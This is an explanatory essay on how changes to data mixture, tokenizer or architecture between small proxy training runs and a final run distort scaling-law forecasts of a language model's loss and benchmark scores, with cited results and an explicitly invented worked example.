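# How recipe changes between small test runs and the final training run distort forecasts of an AI model's capabilities

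## How small training runs are used to forecast a large one

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. To estimate how capable such a model will be before they build it, developers can train several much smaller models, measure how performance improves with size, and extend the trend. The practice took hold after 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude of scale. The small training runs are called proxy runs, and the large one is the target run. The two have to share a recipe, meaning everything that defines a training run apart from its size, such as the mixture of data and the design of the network. If the developers change the recipe between the proxy runs and the target run, the forecast applies to a large model trained with the old recipe instead of the one they actually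 train.

The forecasts concern pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Tokens are usually words or parts of words, and a program called the tokenizer splits the text into them. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, of which a large model has billions. The number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, set the size of a run. The run's compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it takes, is roughly C = 6ND. For each parameter and token, training takes one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, then about four more operations to work out how to correct it.

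Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. The model's overall loss is the average of these values over text held out of training. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.5 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 8%, and a loss of 2.0 means about 14%.

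Developers want to know a model's abilities early because the target run is too expensive to treat as an experiment. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), called such predictions "a powerful tool for driving investment", since they let a team propose a project costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that it will work. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hinted Scaling Laws* that laws that predict task scores would also help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, experiments now account for more of the cost of developing a model than the final training run does, so developers also save money by settling design questions with small runs.

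### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of size. The standard one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 study produced a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on finite data. The exponents a and b set how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow.

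To use the formula, a developer trains proxy runs at various combinations of N and D, records the final loss of each, and uses a computer to find the five constants that best fit those losses. Entering the target run's N and D then gives its predicted loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of the Chinchilla study's runs and got E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With these constants, a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens should reach a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, or about 2.53. For a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 4,900 times the compute, the predicted loss is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97, most of which is the 1.82 that no amount of scale removes.

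The refit was necessary because the original fitting program had stopped too early and produced the wrong constants. The published values implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected curve gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. The same runs can therefore lead to quite different advice depending on how carefully someone fits the curve. The small models also have to be well tuned. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many settings of hyperparameters, such as learning rate, they tried at each size. They could see no law with 4 settings, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256.

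*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to losses from 485 published models. The best error it typically obtained was about 4% of the loss. It would be hard to do much better, since retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%. Assuming instead that the target model would match the best of the small models gave an average error of 18%.

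### From loss to a task score: the OLMo 2 ladder

Users and safety teams care less about a model's loss than about its scores on downstream tasks, which test abilities such as answering questions or writing code. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on these tasks. Forecasters therefore usually work in two steps. They use a compute-to-loss curve to predict the target model's loss, then a loss-to-task curve to convert that loss into a score. Meta used this method for Llama 3.

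The most fully documented example comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which trained a "ladder" of small models to predict the performance of two of its own OLMo 2 models. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The ladder had models with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each size was trained at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, for a total of 16 proxy runs. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13B model trained on 5 trillion. Together, the proxy runs took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, which is 3.2% of the compute used for the 7B target, 1.3% of that used for the 13B target, and under 1% of the two combined.

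The loss in the first step was not loss on general text. For each test question the researchers measured how improbable the model found the correct answer, and divided by the answer's length in bytes. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to this task loss, separately for each of eight tasks. For MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects, the fit was

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

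The second step used an S-shaped curve. A weak model has a high task loss and guesses at random; a strong one has a low loss and approaches a perfect score. For MMLU the fitted curve was

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

which runs from 26% at high loss, about what guessing among four options earns, up to 100%. Final results from 16 runs would be few points for fitting such a curve, so the researchers also used snapshots saved during training, about 1,400 points in all.

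Chained together, the two steps missed the true accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B. The average hides a wide spread:

| Task | What it tests | Questions | Error, 7B (points) | Error, 13B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic exam questions | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
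| HellaSwag | Continuing an everyday scene | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science facts | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | School science, easier | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, harder | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

On the two ARC tests, the error began in the first step, which predicted a task loss 7% to 16% too high and so made the accuracy forecast too low. CommonsenseQA had a similar first-step error, 12% for the 7B model and 19% for the 13B, but its final error stayed near 3 points because the curve that converts its task loss to accuracy is the shallowest of the eight. The second step tended to be less accurate on tests where the largest ladder model's task loss fluctuated more between its last few snapshots (a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B target), which gives developers some warning of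 which forecasts to distrust. When Bhagia and colleagues later used the same ladder to forecast a 32B model, the errors grew but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

These are good results, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The ladder used the same architecture and data mixture as its targets. The larger models' internal layers had somewhat different proportions, and the 13B model's peak learning rate was three times that of the 7B model, whose settings the researchers had used to derive the ladder's. These differences probably had little effect on accuracy, since the forecasts for the 13B model were nearly as good as those for the 7B. A more important limitation is that the researchers compared forecasts with results at the end of the first stage of pretraining, before mid-training, a late stage on a different and usually higher-quality mixture that can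 raise scores considerably. The OLMo 2 models that the Allen Institute released had gone through mid-training, so the 4-point error applies to intermediate versions of those models.

The test format also helped. The researchers scored each question by which full answer the model gave the highest probability, and even small models improve measurably in this format. When the model must instead name the letter of the right option, small models score no better than chance, and the ability appears only at several billion parameters. To forecast scores in the letter format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use part of the target runs themselves, the first quarter of training for the 13B model and about the first half for the 7B.

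### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Every step in a chain adds error, which is a reason to skip the loss altogether. OpenAI did so when it extrapolated GPT-4's pass rate on coding problems from much smaller runs. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, made the general case for this at Apple, with 130 training runs of up to 17 billion parameters and twelve benchmarks. Their law has only two constants per benchmark:

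−log Q = G/C^g

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, C is compute, and G and g are fitted. The law applies at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, here 20; a longer version with separate terms for N and D covers other ratios. The simple law, fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, predicted larger runs with an average error of 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on the science quiz SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a direct comparison, its relative error averaged about 2%, compared with 6% to 7% for two-step fits. The two-step curves often fitted the small runs better but still predicted the large ones worse.

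Bhagia and colleagues had tried a one-step fit on the OLMo ladder and found the opposite, with average errors above 30 points. Two differences make the findings less contradictory. The OLMo formula had seven constants fitted to only 16 final results. It also had to extrapolate much further: the 7B target took about 80 times the compute of the largest ladder run, and the 13B target about 200 times. Apple's largest test run was 6.7 times beyond the fitted range. The Apple results show that a one-step fit works well over a short extrapolation when it is based on many runs, but they don't show whether it would work over one as long as the ladder's.

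Direct fits need small models that score above chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues worked with Delphi, a public family of models trained at twelve levels of compute, whose largest member used 10^23 FLOPs and solved 25.9% of the problems in GSM8K. A standard curve fitted to models of up to 10^22 FLOPs underestimated this score by 12 points, because most of those models solved almost none of the problems. The researchers then made the test easier by varying amounts. In their best variant, a stronger model that can see the worked solution influences each token the small model produces. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and the researchers could fit one curve to compute and help together. With help set to zero, a curve fitted to models of at most 10^20 FLOPs predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points.

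A more radical approach replaces fixed formulas with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains one on the histories of published models to predict the rest of a run's accuracy curve from its early part. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for S-shaped curves. Because the method needs the early part of the target run's accuracy curve, it is less useful to a developer who has not yet committed to that run.

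### What the forecast takes for granted

The fitted formulas take only size as input, either N and D or C. The fitted constants absorb the effects of everything else about the training runs, including the data mixture, the tokenizer, the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), the rules for setting its hyperparameters, and the teacher model if the small models learned from a stronger model's outputs. A forecast therefore assumes that these stay the same in the large run. Training length relative to model size is a partial exception, because the longer formulas include D, but the simple compute law holds only at the ratio of D to N used in the runs it was fitted to. Forecasts also depend on how the formulas are fitted. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) list the equation, the training setup and the optimization method among the things that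 vary between studies and may change the conclusions.

Krajewski and colleagues warn that the exponents of their own law may depend on the training recipe, and they tested only one modern recipe. When they repeated the experiment on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the law still fitted the general question-answering tests, but with different constants. The models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics at any level of compute tested, so a forecast of coding ability based on the original training data would have been useless for models trained on C4.

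Choshen and colleagues compared model families, sets of models that share architecture and training data and differ only in size and training length. They found that all five constants of the scaling law differed greatly between families. Still, constants from one family can sometimes be used to forecast another. When the researchers took A and a from earlier work and fitted only the other three, they predicted the loss of a 7B model from an earlier OLMo family to within 1%, using snapshots of a 1B model. When they applied the same method to OPT, a family from Meta, their prediction for the 175-billion-parameter model's loss was off by 37% when extrapolating from 8.7 billion parameters and by 15% when extrapolating from 30 billion.

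## How a recipe change becomes forecast error

Because the constants of a scaling law absorb the recipe, someone can accept all the accuracy figures for the OLMo ladder and Apple's fits and still doubt that such forecasts describe the models developers go on to build. The objection has four premises:

1. A forecast from proxy runs is conditional on the recipe those runs shared.
2. The target run uses another recipe.
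3. The difference in recipe moves the target's capability by more than the forecast's stated error.
4. Nobody can compute that movement beforehand.

If all four hold, a stated error of 2 or 4 points describes how well forecasters can predict a full-size model trained with the small test runs' recipe, and nobody is going to train that model.

Few researchers would dispute that forecasts depend on the recipe staying the same. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy model as one trained with the original recipe but far less compute. It cites many successful predictions from small models to larger ones, including an accurate forecast for a 67B model from proxies trained with a thousandth of its compute, and many failed predictions from one recipe to another. Several of the works it reviews report that scaling laws hold only while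 the composition of the pretraining data stays the same.

Developers' disclosures about their large runs can partly show whether final training runs use a different recipe from the small test runs. Measuring the size of the effect requires experiments that change the data mixture, tokenizer, architecture, training length or teacher model and compare the results.

The claim that nobody can compute the movement beforehand is the easiest to attack, at least in its strong form. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a law that predicts how the best data mixture shifts as models grow. The researchers fitted it only to models of 122 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, then used it to choose a mixture for a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, about 25 times the compute. That mixture matched the loss of one chosen by a rival law fitted to data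 that included the larger scale. Small runs can therefore sometimes yield the right answer, but the researchers could confirm it only by training the larger model. König and colleagues defend this weaker form of the claim, that experiments on proxy models alone can't establish that their results carry over to another scale or recipe. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) adds that relatively few studies have investigated when such results carry over. The best evidence would come from forecasts published before the target run finished, such as those of the open Marin project.

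### The reply: refit before launch

Developers can train new proxy runs on the recipe they have chosen and fit the curves again instead of forecasting from an old recipe, so the second premise is false. They usually have enough compute to do this, as the small amount used for the OLMo ladder suggests.

OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4.5, a very large model it released in 2025. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes staff mentioning "a number of very large de-risking runs" in a talk about the project. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-written summary of the same talk, reports that work began about a year before the training run and included scaling studies to check that the benefits of new features persisted. Mark Chen of OpenAI, explaining the model's name to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, said that the company can predict the gain from a tenfold increase in compute combined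 with improvements in efficiency, and that GPT-4.5 was in line with the trend, but he gave no figures.

Refitting the forecast to new proxy runs helps, but it covers only what the developer has decided by then. OpenAI's staff also made changes during the GPT-4.5 run, and Deciphr AI quotes a staff member as saying that some of the changes worked better than expected. New proxy runs also help little with abilities that small models lack altogether, such as coding in Apple's models trained on C4.

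### Three routes to error

A recipe change can cause an error in either step of a two-step forecast, or in the units of the loss that connects the steps.

**The compute-to-loss curve moves.** With a better optimizer or architecture, the target run reaches a lower loss for the same compute. Researchers usually express the gain as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to reach the same loss.

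**The loss-to-task curve moves.** Two models with the same loss then get different task scores. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capability, even if they differ in scale, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. They checked this for two versions of the transformer, the standard language model design, and accuracy followed the same curve against loss in both. They warn that this no longer holds when the data changes. A developer who watches only the loss won't notice the shift, because the loss forecast can still be correct.

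**A new tokenizer changes the units of loss.** Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Suppose one tokenizer splits a passage into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. Two models that assign the whole passage the same probability, with a total loss of 500, have losses of 2.0 and 2.5 per token. A forecaster who puts the 2.5 into a loss-to-task curve fitted with the first tokenizer will predict a much weaker model than the real one. Measuring loss in bits per byte removes this error. The number of tokens in the training data also depends on the tokenizer, and Li and colleagues note that counting characters may be more appropriate when tokenizers vary.

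If developers replace the held-out text when they change the training data, the old and new losses measure different things. If they keep it but the new training data contains similar text, the loss falls partly because the model has memorized more. OpenAI's staff said in the GPT-4.5 talk that their best held-out text was the company's internal code, which they knew was not public.

### A worked example

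The following example uses invented parameters. Suppose that a developer's proxy runs predict a loss of 2.30 for the target run. Of this, 1.80 is the irreducible part, E. The other 0.50 is reducible loss, and it falls with compute as 1/C^0.05. The developer then adopts a new recipe with a compute multiplier of 3. The target run now performs as if it had three times the compute, and its reducible loss is

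0.50 × 3^(−0.05) = 0.473

The loss is therefore 2.273, which is 0.027, or about 1%, below the forecast. Real constants can give a similar result. In the refitted Chinchilla law, the 70B model's reducible loss is smaller (about 0.16) but falls faster with compute (the exponent is about 0.18), so a multiplier of 3 would lower the loss by about 0.028.

To convert loss into a score, suppose that the task is a multiple-choice test with four options, so that guessing earns 25%, and that the fitted curve is

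score = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(20(L − 2.30)))

The 20 is the steepness of the curve, and 2.30 is its midpoint, the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect. The target run's forecast loss is also 2.30. The first row below shows the new recipe's effect on the score. The second row shows an easier test with the same curve but a midpoint of 2.47, so the model already scores near the top. In the third row, the new recipe leaves the loss unchanged but moves the original test's midpoint by 0.027, as might happen if the developer added training data that resembled the test.

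| Effect of the new recipe | Forecast loss | Actual loss | Forecast score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls, test at its midpoint | 2.300 | 2.273 | 62.5% | 72.3% |
| Loss falls, test near its plateau | 2.300 | 2.273 | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Loss unchanged, midpoint moves to 2.327 | 2.300 | 2.300 | 62.5% | 72.4% |

The same 1% error in the loss produces a 10-point error in the score on one test and a 1-point error on the other, so no single figure describes how much a recipe change distorts a forecast. The size of the error depends on where the model stands on each test and how steep the curve is. With a steepness of 5, the 10-point error would be 2.5 points. In the third row, the developer predicted the loss exactly but still got the score wrong by 10 points.

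### Changes of level and changes of slope

The example assumed that the new recipe is worth three times the compute at every scale. This changes the reducible loss from K/C^p to K/(mC)^p, where m is the multiplier and K and p are the old recipe's constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes, these are parallel straight lines, so the new recipe changes the line's level but not its slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same possibility for a general capability score plotted against the logarithm of compute. It also describes a change in slope, where the gain from better algorithms depends on how much compute the developer has, but its main estimates of algorithmic progress assume a constant slope.

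A change of level is easy to find in small runs. Suppose the proxy runs in the example cover a tenfold range of compute, and the target uses 1,000 times as much compute as the largest proxy run. The multiplier of 3 then lowers the loss by 0.042 in the smallest proxy run and 0.038 in the largest. Both reductions are bigger than the 0.027 in the target because small models have more reducible loss to remove. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that if a developer somehow knew the multiplier was constant, a test at one scale would be enough to measure it.

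Now suppose instead that the new recipe has the same loss as the old one in the smallest proxy run, at compute C₀, but an exponent of 0.055 where the old one had 0.050. Its multiplier is then no longer a constant:

m(C) = (C/C₀)^(0.055/0.050 − 1) = (C/C₀)^0.1

In the largest proxy run, the multiplier is 1.26 and the loss is lower by 0.008, or 0.3%. Choshen and colleagues reported random variation of up to 3.5%, so a developer who compared the recipes on the proxy runs would reasonably have concluded that they did not differ. In the target run, however, the multiplier is 2.5, the loss is lower by 0.023, and the score at the midpoint is 8 points higher.

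Some real recipe changes alter the slope, while others mainly alter the level. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared modern transformers with the LSTM, an older type of network, in models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a relatively high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, so it had a steeper slope. Removing four later refinements from the modern transformer, such as its newer activation function and position encoding, hardly changed the slope, so their effect was almost entirely on the level.

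The multiplier can also vary with scale for reasons other than the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing model size much faster than the amount of data, while the Chinchilla study recommended increasing both in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two rules are about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan's group tested and differ in efficiency only at larger ones. Experiments at the scales Kaplan's group tested would therefore have given little reason to switch to the Chinchilla rule.

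Better methods can make a change of slope easier to see. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) proposes dividing one model's error by another's at each level of compute and fitting a curve to the ratio, which shows whether the gap persists, narrows or widens. The researchers trained 255 models for this, at 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. But extrapolating two curves to predict which design will be better at much larger scale remains risky. Lourie and colleagues compared "pre-norm" and "post-norm" transformers, which differ in where they rescale the signals passing through the network, and found that the predicted winner at very large scale depended on an assumption about E, the irreducible loss. Post-norm eventually did better if each design had its own E, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they shared one. Small runs provide little information about E because most of the improvement comes with larger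 models. Estimates of it varied widely even between fits based on 128 runs each.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Henry Josephson, of the University of Chicago's XLab, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the most valuable algorithmic advances have needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A reply published with the post objects that the three largest advances Josephson names, including the transformer, were all first found with about 10^19 FLOPs or less, about seven orders of magnitude below the largest training runs of the time. On this view, a multiplier that grows with scale is not a problem if it grows predictably. The reply concedes that the three examples are unrepresentative, since large advances are easier to spot.

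I think the two positions are closer than they look. The transformer was visibly better than the LSTM in small models, so adopting it did not require a large run. But anyone forecasting the loss would still have been badly wrong if they had assumed that the multiplier measured in small models was constant.

### Which way the error goes

Developers test many changes and keep the ones that help. A forecast made under the old recipe leaves out these gains, so it will usually be too low. That is harmless, even welcome, if the forecast was meant to persuade investors, but more serious if it was meant as a warning. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 70% on a test of dangerous knowledge, the 62.5% forecast in the worked example would have given it no reason to prepare them, even though the model went on to score 72%.

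Some exceptions come from the data. *InfoLaw* (2026) deals with training mixtures that give extra weight to high-quality text and repeat some of it. A traditional scaling law fitted to small models predicted too low a loss at high compute, which makes the forecast too optimistic. Repetition is a plausible reason, because the supply of the best text doesn't grow with the model, and a longer run has to repeat it more often. Forethought cites a paper reporting that data filtering improves performance at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A developer who measured a filter's benefit on proxy runs and added it to the forecast for a large run would overestimate the large run's performance.

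Developers can also forecast too high by counting overlapping gains separately. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the improvements they had tested, they got 21.7 times the efficiency of the LSTM, but the improvements together gave only 7.9 times.

Developers make some recipe changes for reasons other than raising scores. Multi-query attention reduces the memory needed to run a trained model, and developers may adopt a change like this even if it lowers accuracy slightly. A new data mixture may improve a model's code but weaken its general knowledge, so forecasts based on the old mixture would be too low for code tests and too high for knowledge tests. It is therefore reasonable to assume by default that forecasts underestimate a model's overall capability, but that assumption is a poor guide to any particular score.

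### Forecasts at launch and forecasts a year ahead

The objection is much weaker just before a run starts than a year earlier. By launch, the developer knows the architecture, the tokenizer and most of the data plan, and has had the chance to refit the curves to them. The remaining error comes from ordinary extrapolation, changes of slope too small to detect, and anything the team alters during the run.

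Part of the recipe does not yet exist a year before launch. According to Deciphr AI, staff said in the talk on GPT-4.5 that the machine-learning and systems teams began working closely together six to nine months before the launch, and that this work shaped the model's architecture. So nobody could have trained proxy runs on the final design twelve months before launch. Forethought quotes an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, though it doubts the rate would be so high if training runs stopped growing. On that estimate, a developer who forecast a year ahead with the current recipe would miss a threefold gain in compute efficiency, the same multiplier as in the worked example.

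Safety teams and governments need the early forecast to have time to act. Outsiders may still not know the recipe at launch, because developers often keep it secret. König and colleagues point out that even companies that publish a model's parameters commonly withhold its data mixture. Anyone who doesn't know the recipe has to forecast the progress of the developer's research as well as the effect of scale.

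## Changes in the data mixture

A new data mixture can distort both steps of a two-step forecast. It shifts the compute-to-loss curve because models learn more from some texts than from others. It can also shift the loss-to-task curve. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, but a test draws on only a few of them, so two models with the same loss can be good at different things and get different test scores.

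Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, trained small models on about 8 billion tokens each and compared them on five tests. They trained some on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and others on C4, the collection of ordinary web pages that Apple's researchers had also tried. Some models used Llama, a standard transformer, and others used Mamba, which replaces the transformer's attention mechanism with a running summary of the text so far. The first row below gives each model's loss on general text, averaged over five held-out collections. Each of the other rows gives its loss on the correct answers to one test.

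| | Llama, FineWeb-Edu | Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | Llama, C4 | Mamba, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 3.58 | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| MMLU | 2.24 | 2.14 | 5.33 | 5.04 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.73 | 5.27 | 6.25 | 6.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.26 | 5.06 | 5.63 | 5.69 |
| HellaSwag | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.95 | 2.94 |
| PIQA | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Average of the five tests | 4.04 | 3.88 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Of two Llama models with the same loss on general text, the one trained on educational pages has less than half the MMLU loss of the one trained on C4. A forecaster who had fitted the loss-to-task curve to C4 models would have predicted an MMLU loss of about 5.3 for the model trained on educational pages. The C4 models do slightly better on the common-sense tests HellaSwag and PIQA, so applying the same correction to every test would not fix the curve. Changing the training data changed the average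 task loss by more than 0.7, while switching the architecture from Llama to Mamba changed it by at most 0.16.

### Which changes move the loss-to-task curve

These models belong to a larger experiment with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters on three datasets and added published models from the GPT, Llama and Mamba families. For each setup, they plotted the loss on test answers against the loss on general text and fitted

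L_task = K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

The two E terms are irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted. Longer training moves a model along its curve. The researchers then changed one ingredient, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether these fell on the old curve or formed a new one.

Changing the pretraining data clearly changed the curve in most comparisons. Even removing duplicates from the Pile dataset shifted it slightly. With loss measured in bits per byte, a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gave almost the same curve as one with about 50,000. Architecture made very little difference. Model size, context length, learning rate and learning rate schedule had no visible effect.

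In one exception, some published models trained on FineWeb-Edu lay well off the curve of the researchers' own models. Unlike the researchers' models, they use weight tying, meaning the network uses the same table of parameters to read tokens and to predict them. The researchers suspect this is the cause but did not test it. They also cite work in which models that gained layers during training had a different relationship between loss and accuracy from ordinary models.

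If the finding holds for large models, a developer who changes only the architecture can keep the old loss-to-task curve and refit the compute-to-loss curve, but one who changes the data has to refit both. But the researchers' own models were small, and they measured loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. Their Mamba models' loss on ARC-Challenge followed a smooth curve even though their accuracy never rose above chance, so a predictable task loss doesn't guarantee predictable accuracy.

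### The cost of ignoring a change of data

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) estimate the error directly in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, using between 2 × 10^17 and 5 × 10^19 FLOPs per model. The datasets ranged from general web pages to a mathematical collection and one containing only code. They then trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, with about 20 times the compute of the largest earlier runs, and tried to predict its loss on test answers.

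The simplest forecast was that a large model trained on the new data would have the same task loss as the large model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The second came from a new scaling law fitted to eight small runs on the new data. The third converted the known loss of the large FineWeb-Edu model into a forecast for the new data, using a relationship between results on the two datasets estimated from the same eight runs. The table shows the average error in task loss over the five other datasets.

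| Test | Assume data makes no difference | Fit a new law to eight runs | Convert the old result using eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 9.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| MMLU, humanities | 11.0% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| MMLU, science and technology | 11.5% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 24.8% | 16.8% | 10.2% |

Errors of about this size caused Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for the two ARC tests to miss by roughly 10 points. The first column probably overstates the usual error, though, because a developer revising a mixture would rarely switch from educational pages to pure code.

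The last two columns support the advice to refit before launch. Refitting on eight small runs removed a third to three-quarters of the error, even without the old data. Converting the old result worked better, but it requires a large model trained on the old mixture, which a developer has only if it has already built a previous generation. ARC-Easy remained hard to predict with every method.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also examined how the compute-to-loss curve changes with the training data. They paired models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens but on different datasets, and compared each model's loss on its own dataset. A formula like the one above fit the relation between the two losses well. Here κ multiplies the exponents of the scaling law, so a value of 1 means that the two datasets give the same slope. κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. K, which changes the level,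 ranged more widely, from 0.55 to 1.72, partly because some text is easier to predict. Changing the data therefore mainly shifts the level of the curve, and small runs can detect that shift. But the slope changes are not negligible. The earlier invented example of a hidden slope change multiplied the exponent by 1.1, which is within the range found between these real datasets.

Their models also show why more scale cannot make up for missing data. When models were trained on general web text with little code, their loss on code fell less with each further improvement on that text. The fitted curves implied that even an infinitely large model trained this way would have a much higher loss on code than one trained on code.

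### The choice of held-out text

The loss-to-task curve depends on both the text developers train on and the text they use to measure loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) shows this with models from an earlier study, some trained on C4 and others on RedPajama, a mixture that includes code. Among models with the same loss on C4, those trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The order reversed when the researchers compared models with the same loss on text in 100 programming languages.

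The two comparisons used the same models and CoQA scores, and differed only in the loss plotted on the horizontal axis. C4 contains little code, so a C4 model has to be stronger overall to match a RedPajama model's loss on code, and at equal code loss it will score higher on CoQA. On HellaSwag, the two groups of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but separate curves when it was measured on code. The choice of held-out text can therefore determine which mixture looks better when a developer compares them at equal loss.

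Lourie, Hu and Cho also measured how often the loss-to-task curve is regular. They examined all 46 tasks from the earlier study and counted a task as predictable if its score improved along a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or stayed flat before improving suddenly.

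The 39% figure has a narrower meaning than the paper's title suggests. A straight line is a demanding standard, and the S-shaped curves that Bhagia and colleagues used can describe some of the sudden improvements. Some irregularity also reflects the range of models tested. The researchers compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and found different trends for three of them. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one study only because that study's models covered a narrow range of losses. A more troubling case was CommonsenseQA, where scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, although both had trained models on C4. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices, so even an unchanged data mixture does not ensure that a curve from one project will fit another.

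### Ranking mixtures with small runs

Developers choosing a data mixture often need to know only which candidate will be best at full size, not its exact score. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how often small runs identify the best candidate correctly. The team trained models on 25 data recipes, including well-known web collections, combinations of them, and versions with stricter filtering or with code removed. They trained each recipe at 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with three random starts per size, for a total of 1,050 models. All the models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter.

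For every pair of recipes, the researchers checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which recipe would score higher at 1 billion parameters on an average of ten tests. They call the share of correct predictions decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. Models of 150 million parameters reached about 80% with roughly 2% of the target's compute. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong.

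Some of those mistakes were inevitable. Two large models trained on the same recipe from different random starts could differ by a couple of points, so the order of two similar recipes is partly luck. Other mistakes happen because one recipe improves faster with scale and overtakes another. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the recipes' performance curves cross but could rarely tell a real crossing from noise. They also tried eight versions of fitting a scaling law to each recipe, which should in principle detect such crossings, but none led to better choices than ranking models of a single size with the same compute.

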